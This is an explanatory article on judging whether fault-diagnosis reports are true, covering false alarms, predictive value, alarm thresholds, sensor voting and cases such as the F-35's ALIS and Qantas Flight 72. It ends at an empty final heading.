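# Checking Whether an AI System's Fault Report Is True

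## What a fault report claims and how it can be false

Fault diagnosis means using a machine's measurements to work out whether one of its parts is defective, and which one. The system that does this is called a diagnoser, whether or not it uses AI, and it produces a fault report. The example here is "The bearing of cooling pump 2 is failing"; the pump and all its numbers are imaginary. This report is false if the bearing is sound, even if some other part is defective. An operator who believes a false report stops the pump and throws away a good bearing, which costs some money. In other settings, a false report can have more serious consequences. *Modular AI for Faults* (Stottler, Finnigan and colleagues, 2025) describes a lunar rover with a solar array 20 metres tall, which has to stay within 3 degrees of vertical while it unfolds. If a diagnoser wrongly reports a lean, the attempt to correct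 it can make the rover unstable.

### Fault, error and failure

People often mix up the words "fault", "error" and "failure". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, arranges them in a chain. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In pump 2, the fault would be a pit in the steel of the bearing, the error would be the rough rotation, and the failure would come when the pump no longer moves enough coolant. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. The chain repeats from one level to the next, so the pump's failure is a fault in the cooling system.

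Control engineers use the words a little differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997 for the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines an error as the gap between a measured or computed value and the true one, and a fault as any unpermitted deviation in a property of the system. Here, a fault means a defect in a component that can make it stop doing its job. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" still matter, because nobody sees the pit while the pump is running, and someone or something has to infer it.

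### Four claims in eight words

In IFAC's terminology, detection (finding that something is wrong) comes first. Diagnosis follows, and includes isolation (finding which part is at fault) and identification (finding how bad the fault is). IFAC's glossary has no entry for prognosis, the prediction that a part now working will fail within a stated time. The sentence about pump 2 makes detection, isolation and identification claims and suggests a prognosis, and each of the four can be false in a different way.

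Detection is false when every part is sound, and the report is then a false alarm. Noise alone can cause one. Suppose a vibration sensor takes a reading every second, a healthy pump averages 5.0 millimetres per second, and random noise scatters the readings with a standard deviation of 0.5. An alarm limit of 6.5 is three standard deviations above normal. A healthy reading exceeds it with a probability of about 0.00135, which gives roughly 117 false crossings over the 86,400 readings in a day. The usual remedy is to wait and see whether the crossing lasts. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) counts such "confirmation times" among the conventional tools of spacecraft fault detection. If the alarm requires three high readings in a row, the probability drops to 0.00135 cubed, or about one false alarm in thirteen years. That figure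 assumes that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. Often it isn't, because a single disturbance, such as a lorry idling outside the pump house, can raise all three readings.

Isolation fails when something is wrong but the report names the wrong component. For example, the vibration sensor may be the broken part. According to Stottler and colleagues, a faulty sensor may give random values, stick at a single value or stick at zero. A sensor stuck at a high value looks on a screen much like a failing pump. Blaming the pump is then wrong isolation rather than a false alarm, because the sensor does have a fault, and a fitter who changes the bearing will find the alarm still there. The sensor may also be working correctly while the vibration comes from pump 1, which stands on the same steel frame. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a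 failed component's bad output reaches the next component as a fault from outside. The trouble can therefore appear in a different component from the one where it began.

*Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (2025) measures a similar mistake, in which the diagnoser picks the right part but the wrong defect. The paper's algorithm classifies simulated friction data from reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a satellite, as healthy or as showing one of four anomalies. For the pair of anomalies it confused most, it reported one in 14% of the data points that actually had the other. Each simulated series contained at most one anomaly, so the test doesn't show how well the algorithm would handle several at once.

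Identification concerns the size of the fault. The bearing of pump 2 may have a real pit, but one so shallow that the pump could run for another two years. Detection and isolation would then be correct, but "failing" would be an exaggeration.

Prognosis is the hardest claim to check, partly because the example gives no date. Adding one, such as "within three weeks", makes the claim testable, but only if everybody agrees on what counts as failure. Stottler and colleagues count a battery as failed once it holds 80% or less of its original charge, even though it still works. A prediction of failure in March may therefore be right by that definition but premature for an operator who could manage with 70%. Also, if the fitter replaces the bearing in week one, nobody will learn whether it would have lasted past week three.

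All of these are false fault reports. A diagnoser can also miss a fault, reporting nothing while the bearing wears out. A stricter alarm limit usually makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common. The share of reports that are true (their predictive value) depends on both the limit and how rare the fault is.

Some true reports look false because the fault doesn't appear during a test. Avižienis and colleagues separate solid faults, which anyone can reproduce under known conditions, from elusive faults, whose triggering conditions nobody can reliably reproduce. Temperature and heavy load are typical triggers. They classify elusive design faults and transient physical faults together as intermittent faults. Suppose the bearing of pump 2 grinds only when the coolant is hot and the pump runs at full speed. A technician who turns the cold shaft by hand, or runs the pump for ten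 minutes in a workshop, feels no grinding and concludes that the report is false. But the fault was dormant during the test, so the technician has established only that the bearing produced no error under those conditions.

### From the sensor to the report

A fault report about the bearing is produced in several steps, and each can introduce a mistake. *SYSAI for System Health Management*, a 2024 NASA study by He and Schumann, describes the general layout. Sensors measure the equipment, a filter cleans the signals, a threshold turns each number into a yes or no, and a diagnostic reasoner uses the pattern of answers to work out which part is at fault. He and Schumann add that much of the machine's internal state usually goes unmeasured. Pump 2, for example, has a sensor on its housing but none inside the bearing.

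Filtering the data can create false anomalies. The best record of this comes from the German Space Operations Center, where a learned detector called ATHMoS has searched the telemetry of the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the detector's false alarms to the smoothing method. The method broke each signal into regular waves, and where a stretch of data ended partway through a cycle, it distorted the signal at the edges, which the detector then flagged. The smoothing also spread real anomalies over far too long a period. A different filter, which works on short local stretches, removed nearly all the false detections at the edges.

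Other false alarms at the same centre arose because the detector looked at only 90 minutes of data at a time, about one orbit. An ordinary change in an on/off setting can look unprecedented in a window that short, so the team plans to use 24 hours for such signals. Total fuel consumption should only ever rise, but sensor noise makes the reading fluctuate, and the detector flagged the fluctuations as new behaviour. Planned manoeuvres also triggered false alarms. Helmsauer and colleagues describe the remaining problem as detections that are mathematically novel but operationally irrelevant.

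Thresholds discard information. Once "6.6 millimetres per second" has become "vibration high", the reasoner cannot distinguish a reading just over the threshold from one far above it. Thresholds can also hide a fault when signals change at different speeds. He and Schumann describe a diagnosis that needs two signals to be low at the same time. One drops slowly, while the other drops fast and recovers before the first has reached its threshold, so the diagnoser misses the fault. The same could happen on pump 2 if a diagnosis needed high vibration and a hot bearing together, but the vibration came in a burst at start-up and the bearing took an hour to warm.

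In one of their simulations, He and Schumann disconnected one of two batteries ten seconds into every run, switched off some of the equipment between 5 and 35 seconds later, and recorded whether the low-voltage alarm went off. Although the same battery was disconnected each time, the alarm went off in some runs and not in others, depending on the starting voltage and how soon the load fell. So whether an alarm goes off depends on the circumstances as well as the fault, even when the reasoner behind it works as designed.

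### Kinds of diagnoser

The simplest diagnoser is a limit check, which compares one measurement with an upper and a lower bound. Engineers can set different bounds for different modes, for example to allow pump 2 to vibrate more at start-up. In a built-in test, the equipment feeds itself a known input, such as a test voltage, and checks the response. Limit checks are widely used, and *Hera AI FDIR* (Voldřich, Málek and colleagues, 2025) still calls them the conventional approach in space operations. They miss abnormal behaviour that stays within the bounds. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* adds that limit and trend checks usually do not allow a diagnosis. For pump 2, a limit check can report only that vibration is high, so any claim about the bearing must come from another source.

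A model-based reasoner can supply it. Engineers describe the machine to it in advance: the components, the connections, and how each part behaves when healthy and in each known kind of fault. The reasoner computes what the sensors ought to show and compares that with what they do show (the difference is a residual). It then looks for the faults, sensor faults included, that would best explain the mismatch. A fault that nobody put in the model may escape it. One compact form of such knowledge is a diagnosability matrix, a table of which fault sets off which symptom. For pump 2 it might look like this:

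| Possible cause | High vibration | High bearing temperature | Low coolant flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | yes | yes | no |
| Vibration sensor stuck high | yes | no | no |
| Loose mounting bolt | yes | no | no |
| Vapour bubbles in the pump | yes | no | yes |

All four causes have the same entry in the vibration column. Adding the temperature and flow columns distinguishes the bearing and the bubbles, but the stuck sensor and the loose bolt still have identical rows, so no one can distinguish those two from these three symptoms alone.

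It is not entirely clear how common model-based reasoners are in practice. *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (Crotti and Colagrossi, 2025) describes onboard model-based methods as a traditional approach, as do Stottler and colleagues, but Capelli and colleagues describe the conventional design as thresholds plus human supervision. Each description probably fits some spacecraft. The reasoner that Stottler and colleagues built for the lunar rover has been tested only on simulated faults.

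Learned diagnosers learn from data. A classifier learns from labelled examples ("healthy", "worn bearing", "loose bolt") and assigns one of those labels to new measurements, so it needs examples of faults that may be very rare. An anomaly detector doesn't need fault examples because it learns what normal operation looks like and flags whatever departs from it. However, a departure is not necessarily a fault, and detecting one does not identify which part is faulty. Stottler and colleagues argue that such methods cannot effectively trace root causes, because they lack labels and get no data from parts without sensors.

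The anomaly detector ATHMoS is in routine use on the ground, where it analyses more than 1,000 telemetry parameters in daily batches and engineers look at what it flags. Detectors that run on the spacecraft itself are mostly still experimental. Helmsauer and colleagues' onboard version of ATHMoS is a proof of concept, and Voldřich and colleagues call their detector for the asteroid probe Hera "nearly production-ready". *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) presents a classifier, also under development, for the engine valves of a space launcher. An added step accumulates evidence over time to reduce false positives.

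Test results for learned diagnosers may overstate how well they detect real faults. Capelli and colleagues trained a neural network on healthy telemetry from the four reaction wheels of a European Space Agency satellite, then tested whether it could distinguish healthy telemetry from telemetry they had artificially corrupted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it never scored below 0.97. But the added disturbances were as strong as the signal, and early wear in a real bearing would presumably be much fainter. Crotti and Colagrossi compared learned classifiers with a simple threshold on simulated spacecraft data and concluded that the classifiers work best as a complement to classical methods.

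The newest kind of system uses language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some researchers have these models diagnose faults directly. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) gave them sensor data at Hitachi and got the best results with summary statistics rather than raw readings. The models' predictions were often poorly calibrated over repeated fault cycles. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) surveys similar research, including a model that combines images and text to diagnose aircraft hydraulic pumps. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025), a probabilistic engine makes the diagnosis and a language model arbitrates. These uses are all experimental, with one modest exception. ESA has a language-model assistant in operation on two missions,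 where it helps flight controllers investigate the root causes of anomalies.

Language models pose a particular danger because they can write fluent claims that the data don't support. A language model can write the whole sentence about pump 2 from data that support only "vibration high", whereas a limit check cannot produce the word "bearing". *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes this as a problem of faithfulness, in which unsupported statements may enter a diagnostic report and readers may be unable to trace them to a source. Researchers have done little to measure how often this happens, and *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) calls the systematic evaluation of language-model diagnoses an open challenge.

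A check on any diagnoser's report has to supply evidence that would differ if the report were false. Similarly, He and Schumann note that a signal can separate two faults only if it behaves differently under each. Rereading pump 2's vibration sensor can't rule out a stuck sensor, because the reading will be high whether the bearing is worn or the sensor is stuck. A thermometer on the bearing can distinguish the two, at least if the bearing is worn enough to run hot.

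## How likely a fault report is to be true

When a diagnoser reports that the bearing of pump 2 is failing, the operator needs three numbers to work out how likely the report is to be true: how common the fault is, the diagnoser's detection rate, and its false-alarm rate. The detection rate is how often the diagnoser reports a fault that is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one when nothing is wrong. Tests normally provide these two rates, but they aren't enough on their own because they describe what the diagnoser does when the bearing's true condition is known, and the operator knows only the report.

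### Bayes' theorem in counts

Suppose a diagnoser makes 100,000 checks on pumps like pump 2, and the bearing is failing in 100 of them. The detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The diagnoser correctly reports 95 of the 100 failing bearings and wrongly reports 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. The operators therefore receive 1,094 reports, of which 95 are true, so the predictive value is 8.7%.

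Bayes' theorem is the general form of this calculation. Let p be the share of checks in which the fault is present, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. True reports make up p × d of all checks and false reports make up (1 − p) × f, so the share of reports that are true is

predictive value = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning true reports divided by false ones. The formula then becomes a multiplication:

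odds after the report = p/(1 − p) × d/f

Before the report, the odds that the bearing was failing were 1 to 999. The ratio d/f, known as the likelihood ratio, is 95 here, so the odds afterwards are 95 to 999. The same diagnoser multiplies the odds by 95 on any pump, but the starting odds can vary widely. If pump 2 is old, and one in twenty bearings of that age is failing, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The report raises them to 5 to 1, so it has an 83% chance of being true. An operator who doesn't know how often such bearings fail can't tell which case applies, however well the manufacturer has tested the diagnoser.

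When faults are rare, detecting more of them barely improves the predictive value of a report. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% adds five true reports and lifts the predictive value to 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. For 90% of the reports to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500.

A second check can achieve much the same. Suppose another check, with the same two rates, examines each of the 1,094 reports, and the operators act only if it agrees. It confirms 95% of the 95 true reports, or about 90, and 1% of the 999 false ones, or about 10, so 90% of the confirmed reports are true. But it also rejects about five true reports. The diagnoser had already missed five faults, so the operators now miss nearly 10 of the 100 failing bearings. The calculation also assumes independent errors, meaning that the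 second check is no more likely to be wrong about a sound bearing that the diagnoser reported as failing than about any other sound bearing. If the same stray vibration causes both to err, the second check could confirm most of the 999 false reports.

The example so far has considered only a sound or failing bearing, but a loose bolt can produce the same high vibration reading. Suppose a loose bolt does so as reliably as a worn bearing, and loose bolts are five times as common. A high reading is then five times as likely to come from a loose bolt as from a worn bearing, so a diagnoser that always reports a worn bearing will be wrong about at least five in six high readings.

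### Where to set the limit

Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate simply by raising the alarm limit. Suppose a failing bearing raises pump 2's average reading from 5.0 to 6.5 millimetres per second, with the same standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 faults in 100,000 single readings, the average results would be:

| Alarm limit (mm/s) | Real faults reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are true |
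|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 97.7 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 6.0 | 84.1 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| 6.5 | 50.0 | 135 | 27% |
| 7.0 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 83% |

At the highest limit, most reports are true, but five in six failing bearings go unreported. None of these limits looks good, and the choice depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with an unnecessary stop.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible limit. It runs from one corner, where the limit is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, to the opposite corner, where everything does. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line between the two, and a good diagnoser gives a curve well above that line. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing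 pump reads higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

With the limit at 6.0, more than 96% of the reports for pump 2 are false, even though the area under the curve is 0.98, which would look excellent in a paper. The area doesn't depend on how rare the fault is, and it includes parts of the curve where the false-alarm rate is 20% or 50%, which no operator would accept. With one fault in a thousand checks, the detection rate must be 999 times the false-alarm rate for even half the reports to be true. Only the extreme left edge of the curve meets that condition, and readers can learn little about that edge from a published area.

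Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, which changing the limit cannot do. If the diagnoser compares the average of four readings with the limit, and the noise in each reading is independent, the scatter halves. With the limit at 6.0, it then reports about 98 of the 100 faults and raises about three false alarms, so 97% of its reports are true. The idling lorry would make these figures wrong too, because the noise in the four readings would no longer be independent.

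### Error rates from limited data

The rates of 95% and 1% were assumptions. For a real diagnoser, engineers have to estimate them from tests, and they rarely have many faults to test on. Suppose they run the diagnoser on 300 healthy pumps and get no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of no false alarms in 300 checks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the rate is no higher than the 1 in 9,500 from the earlier example, engineers would need about 28,000 healthy checks without a false alarm.

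The detection rate is usually harder to establish because failing bearings are scarcer than sound ones. If a diagnoser catches all 20 failing bearings in a test, we can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that its detection rate is at least 86%. These bounds also assume that the tested pumps resemble the ones in service. 300 readings from one pump in one afternoon would be much weaker evidence than one reading from each of 300 pumps.

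Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the limit so that the false-alarm rate has a guaranteed maximum, without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. Engineers first collect, say, 999 readings from healthy pumps and score each one for how strange it looks. Then they score the new reading and find its place in the ranking. If the new pump is healthy and its reading arose in the same way as the other 999, each of the 1,000 places is equally likely, so an alarm that goes off only for the ten strangest has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This guarantee holds for any scoring formula, including the output of a neural network that nobody fully understands, but an alarm with a bad formula will catch fewer real faults.

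The lowest ceiling the method can guarantee depends on the number of healthy examples. With 99 examples, it is 1 in 100, and a ceiling of 1 in 9,500 requires about 9,500 examples.

The more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new readings together would be equally probable in any order. Hot weather, a software update or a new running speed can violate this assumption. So can ageing, because a healthy older pump may vibrate more than it did when engineers collected the examples. The guarantee also holds only on average across all readings. If a tenth of all readings come from start-ups, the alarm could go off falsely on 10% of start-up readings and at no other time, and still meet the 1% ceiling.

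Limiting the false-alarm rate does not limit the share of reports that are false. At 1%, conformal prediction still permits the 999 false reports in the original example. To control the share, statisticians can also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the limit for a whole batch of checks according to how many of them stand out. Suppose they want no more than 10% of reports to be false on average, and the procedure yields 100 reports from 100,000 checks. Each reported reading must then be stranger than all but about 1 in 10,000 healthy ones, which again requires a very large number of healthy examples.

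Another version is for diagnosers that name the faulty part. It gives a set of possible labels, such as "worn bearing or loose bolt", and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, for example, 95% of cases. The set shows when a diagnosis is ambiguous, but the guarantee can be almost meaningless when faults are rare. If 99.9% of the pumps are healthy, a diagnoser that always answers "healthy" meets the guarantee and misses every fault. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each fault separately, provided they have enough examples of each. No version covers a fault that is missing from the list of labels.

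### Measures that people confuse

"False-positive rate" can mean at least two things. Statisticians normally mean the false-alarm rate, while people who deal with the alarms often mean the share of reports that are false. In the 100,000-check example, the figures are 1% and 91%. A brochure and a complaint could quote these two numbers about the same diagnoser, and both would be accurate. Aviation adds a measure in flight hours:

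| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | false reports ÷ checks on sound parts | 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1% |
| Share of reports that are false | false reports ÷ all reports | 999 ÷ 1,094 = 91% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | hours flown ÷ false reports | about 100, with one check per hour |

The number of hours between false alarms depends on how often the diagnoser checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, checking once an hour gives a false alarm about every 100 hours, while checking once a second gives one about every 100 seconds. The measure also leaves out true reports, so a diagnoser that is switched off would get a perfect score.

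### The F-35's record

The F-35 fighter has an unusually detailed public record of false alarms. Its Prognostic Health Management system produces fault codes during flight, and a ground system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), processes them for maintainers.

Michael Turner, a congressman who chaired the House panel on tactical air and land forces, told a hearing that ALIS had an 80% false-positive rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* dates the hearing to 14 April but gives no year; it was most likely 2015. Turner was relaying what his delegation had learned on a visit to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where maintainers described their problems with the system. The article doesn't define the figure or cite a measurement behind it. Sean Stackley, the Navy's acquisition chief, agreed at the hearing that false positives were a real concern,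 but the article doesn't report that he confirmed the figure. Turner probably meant that four out of five fault reports were false. A false-alarm rate in the strict sense is the share of checks on sound parts that raise an alarm, and 80% would hardly be credible for that.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, published measurements in its annual report for fiscal 2014. The requirements in the table apply to a mature fleet with 200,000 flight hours, but the F-35s had flown about 22,000 hours by October 2014.

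| Measure | Required | May 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical failures that the system is able to detect | 98% | 74% | 81% |
| Detectable failures that it detects correctly | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Electronic faults traced to one replaceable component | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| Other faults traced to one replaceable component | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Other faults traced to three components or fewer | 90% | 80% | 85% |
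| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Flight hours between false alarms critical to flight safety | 450 | 69 | 170 |

The requirement allowed one false alarm every 50 flight hours. In May 2014 there was one about every 14 minutes, more than 200 times the allowed rate and more than twice the rate a year before. False alarms critical to flight safety became rarer over the same year but were still much more frequent than the requirement allowed.

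Detection improved while false alarms in general became more frequent. A looser alarm limit would have this effect, but so could new software or additional monitoring, and DOT&E doesn't give a cause. Multiplying 81% by 81% suggests the system still detected only about two thirds of mission-critical failures, assuming it did as well on those as on other detectable failures.

The table doesn't include the share of reports that were false, but another figure in the same report allows a rough estimate. In the three months to August 2014, the three variants of the F-35 needed unscheduled maintenance once every 0.84 to 0.96 flight hours. If every such event had begun with one true fault report, there would have been about 1.1 true reports per flight hour. There was a false alarm every 0.23 hours, or about 4.3 per flight hour. That would make roughly 80% of the reports false, which matches Turner's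 figure. The share of false reports could well be higher, because many maintenance events, such as changing a worn tyre, involve no fault report, and false alarms may have prompted others. One real failure could also set off several codes, which would lower the share, so the estimate makes 80% plausible but can't confirm it.

Maintainers responded by running built-in tests by hand, doing extra inspections and relying on the contractor's staff. DOT&E noted that this helped them find faults but increased maintenance hours per flight hour and reduced the number of flights.

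Measures in flight hours also depend on what people agree to count. The report describes a programme in which about 30 of nearly 100 aircraft had received an improved actuator for the horizontal tail. The programme stopped counting failures of the old actuator, which the other aircraft still carried, but kept counting the whole fleet's flight hours. This could make the part look up to three times as reliable as it was. Hours between false alarms would rise in the same way if people stopped counting certain false codes.

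By fiscal 2017 the programme was testing a filter for the fault codes. According to DOT&E, the filter was meant to reduce ordinary false alarms, "sympathetic" codes (where one failure generates several work orders), and nuisance codes that appear only on aircraft with an unusual configuration, such as test aircraft. Sympathetic codes make predictive value harder to calculate, because they respond to a real failure but can send maintainers to sound parts. The same annual report describes an inconsistency within ALIS that testers first noticed in December 2012. One application used the fault codes and listed certain aircraft as unfit for any mission, while another used a list of essential functions and showed the same aircraft as fit.

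The filter reached the field with a version of ALIS described in the DOT&E report for fiscal 2019. That report found that users still lacked confidence in ALIS, although its criticisms extended well beyond false alarms. DOT&E's F-35 chapter for fiscal 2024, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, gives no figure for false alarms, so it doesn't show how well the filter has worked. It lists "incorrect aircraft diagnostics" among the reasons some removed parts later pass their tests at the repair site, but doesn't estimate how many.

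The 2024 chapter also describes faults that rarely enter the records. When the mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. ALIS can't log these resets automatically, and entering them by hand is cumbersome, so pilots seldom do it. A detection rate calculated from the maintenance database will therefore leave out many of these failures and may be too high.

### Airline maintenance

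Airlines increasingly use software that predicts failures from flight data, but reliable public figures for how many of its alerts are false are scarce. The available claims come mostly from vendors. iFactory's *Predictive Maintenance for Aerospace*, an undated page by a software vendor, credits GE Aerospace's models with 45% higher detection rates and half the false alerts across more than 45,000 commercial engines. This claim is second-hand, and without the earlier number of false alerts, readers can't calculate what share of the remaining alerts is true. In the 100,000-check example, halving the false reports would raise the predictive value from 8.7% to 16%, so about five in six reports would still be false.

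Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice write in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025) that the industry often measures the performance of alerts "prematurely or not at all". They propose to manage a catalogue of thousands of alerts mainly by what airlines do with them. An alert counts as good if airlines usually accept it and act on it, and as poor if they reject it or let it expire. Engineers would calculate precision (predictive value) and recall (detection rate) only for the worst-performing alerts.

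This is practical, because working out precision takes records of removed parts and logbook entries that may not be available. But it measures whether airlines trust an alert, and an airline can act on a false alert and replace a sound valve. If nobody tests the valve afterwards, the alert counts as a success. Conversely, Sindewald and colleagues warn that a shortage of spare parts can make a good alert look bad.

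An alert can get worse without any change to its software. Sindewald and colleagues give the example of a valve on the Boeing 737 MAX that regulates cooling air for the engine bleed system. Most failures of the valve came from a torn seal in its actuator, and Boeing developed an alert that recognised the early signs of tearing. The supplier then modified the valve, and failures became much rarer. Sindewald and colleagues give no error rates, but the effect can be illustrated with the 100,000-check example. If the modification cuts the number of real faults from 100 to 10 and the diagnoser keeps its old error rates, there are about 9.5 true reports to 1,000 false ones, and the predictive value drops from 8.7% to less than 1%. Boeing is now switching off the alerts for airlines that have reported fitting the modified valve, a process that has already taken many years.

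## Voting among duplicate sensors

If the vibration sensor on pump 2 sticks at a high value, a second vibration sensor on the same housing will keep reading about 5.0 millimetres per second, and the operator will see that the two disagree. Duplicate sensors can show whether the reading behind a fault report is real, but not what caused it. A stuck sensor and a loose bolt had identical rows in the table of symptoms, but the operator can use a second sensor to distinguish them because a loose bolt shakes both sensors. A worn bearing also shakes both, so the operator can't use the second sensor to distinguish it from a loose bolt.

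### Two sensors or three

Suppose one sensor reads 5.1 and the other 9.8. At least one of them is wrong, but the operator can't tell which from the readings alone. The operator can stop the pump whenever either sensor reads high, or only when both do.

A third sensor that reads 5.2 makes it likely that 9.8 is the false value. If each sensor has its own alarm limit, the system can stop the pump when at least two of the three readings are over the limit. This is called two-out-of-three voting, or k-out-of-n voting in general. If the system needs a number, it can take the median, which is the middle reading, here 5.2. Using the average would let one bad sensor stop a healthy pump, because the average is 6.7 and the alarm limit is 6.5.

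With one bad sensor out of three, the median always lies within the range of the two good readings. If the bad reading is the highest, the median is the higher of the good ones, and if it is the lowest, the median is the lower of them. If the bad reading is in the middle, it becomes the median but does little harm, because it lies between the two good ones. If two bad sensors err in the same direction, the median is a bad reading, just as the two would outvote the good sensor. In 1985, for example, failing temperature sensors shut down a working engine on a Space Shuttle during its ascent.

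To exclude a bad sensor altogether, engineers also have to decide how large a disagreement counts and how long it must last. Healthy sensors never agree exactly. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, two healthy sensors will differ by more than 0.5 in almost half of all comparisons, so a tolerance that tight would repeatedly flag good sensors as faulty. A very loose tolerance lets a slowly drifting sensor keep affecting the result. The waiting time involves a similar tradeoff, which mattered a great deal on Qantas Flight 72.

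### What each arrangement achieves

Suppose each channel (a sensor with its alarm limit) has a 1% chance of signalling high vibration when the vibration is normal, and a 1% chance of failing to signal when it is high. When enough channels signal, the pump stops automatically (a trip). If the channels err independently, the arrangements compare as follows. The last column assumes, as before, that vibration is high in 100 of 100,000 checks.

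| Arrangement | False trips | Misses | Share of trips that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| One out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 91% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 77% |

With one-out-of-two voting, a healthy pump keeps running only if both channels correctly stay silent. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, which leaves a 1.99% chance of a false trip. A miss requires both channels to fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Two-out-of-two voting swaps the false-trip and miss probabilities, because both channels must be wrong to cause a false trip, while either one can cause a miss.

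For any k and n, if each channel trips falsely with probability p, the chance of a false trip is the chance that at least k of them do so together:

false trips = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i channels from n. For two out of three, the sum reduces to 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.0298% when p is 1%. The same formula gives the chance of a miss if p becomes the chance that one channel misses and k becomes n − k + 1, the number of silent channels needed to block the trip. For two out of three, n − k + 1 is also 2, so the two kinds of mistake are equally likely if each channel is as likely to miss as to give a false alarm.

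Voting helps good sensors more than poor ones. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false trip, two-out-of-three voting makes false trips about 34 times rarer than with a single channel. At 10%, the improvement is less than fourfold. At 50% there is no improvement, and above that voting is worse than using one sensor. These figures assume that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as one bad calibration applied to all three sensors, can remove most of the gain.

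Process plants often choose two-out-of-three voting because they need to avoid both missed dangers and false trips. Missing dangerous pressure in a reactor could lead to an explosion, while a false trip loses production and forces a restart, which has its own hazards. A plant that could tolerate false trips would do better with one-out-of-two voting, which misses fewer dangerous conditions and needs one fewer sensor. Two-out-of-three voting also lets a technician take one channel out for calibration while the other two keep protecting the plant.

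This advantage can become a weakness if nobody knows that a channel is out. Suppose one of three sensors has failed and signals "high" permanently. Either of the other two can now trip the pump, so the vote is effectively one out of two, and false trips rise from 0.03% to 1.99%. If the failed sensor never signals, both of the others must signal to trip the pump, and misses rise to 1.99%. In either case the pump may run normally for years, since the remaining sensors usually give the right answer.

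### Validity flags and Qantas Flight 72

A sensor unit often sends a validity flag with each value to show whether the unit's own tests have found a problem. On the Airbus A330, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one setting means normal operation, another means that the unit has detected a failure in itself, and a third means that it couldn't compute the value for some other reason. The flight computers ignore values flagged as invalid and compare the rest. The flag is a fault report that the unit makes about itself, and it can be false.

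On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data inertial reference units, which supply other aircraft systems with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and orientation. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, and two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit's processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, but investigators never established why.

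The inertial half of unit 1 flagged its data as invalid, and a fault message appeared. The air data half kept marking most of its output as valid, including the spikes. Investigators could tell the two apart because the aircraft carried two recorders. One switched to another source when unit 1 flagged inertial data as invalid, while the other kept recording unit 1 for most measurements. At first, the inertial spikes appeared only on the second recorder, but the air data spikes appeared on both.

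Unit 1 also set off false reports about other equipment. The crew received 22 different fault messages and flags during the rest of the flight, and the ATSB classed eight of them as spurious. The spurious ones included reports of faults in both GPS receivers and in the heaters that keep ice off the captain's sensors. The GPS receivers had recorded no faults, and the computer that controls the heaters passed its tests.

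Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding as well. For most of the flight after the second dive, the stall warning used the highest angle of attack that any of the three units marked as valid. This one-out-of-three voting is reasonable when missing a real stall could destroy the aircraft, but it lets a single faulty unit set off the warning. The captain compared the instruments himself. His display was fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those.

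### How the spikes passed the filter

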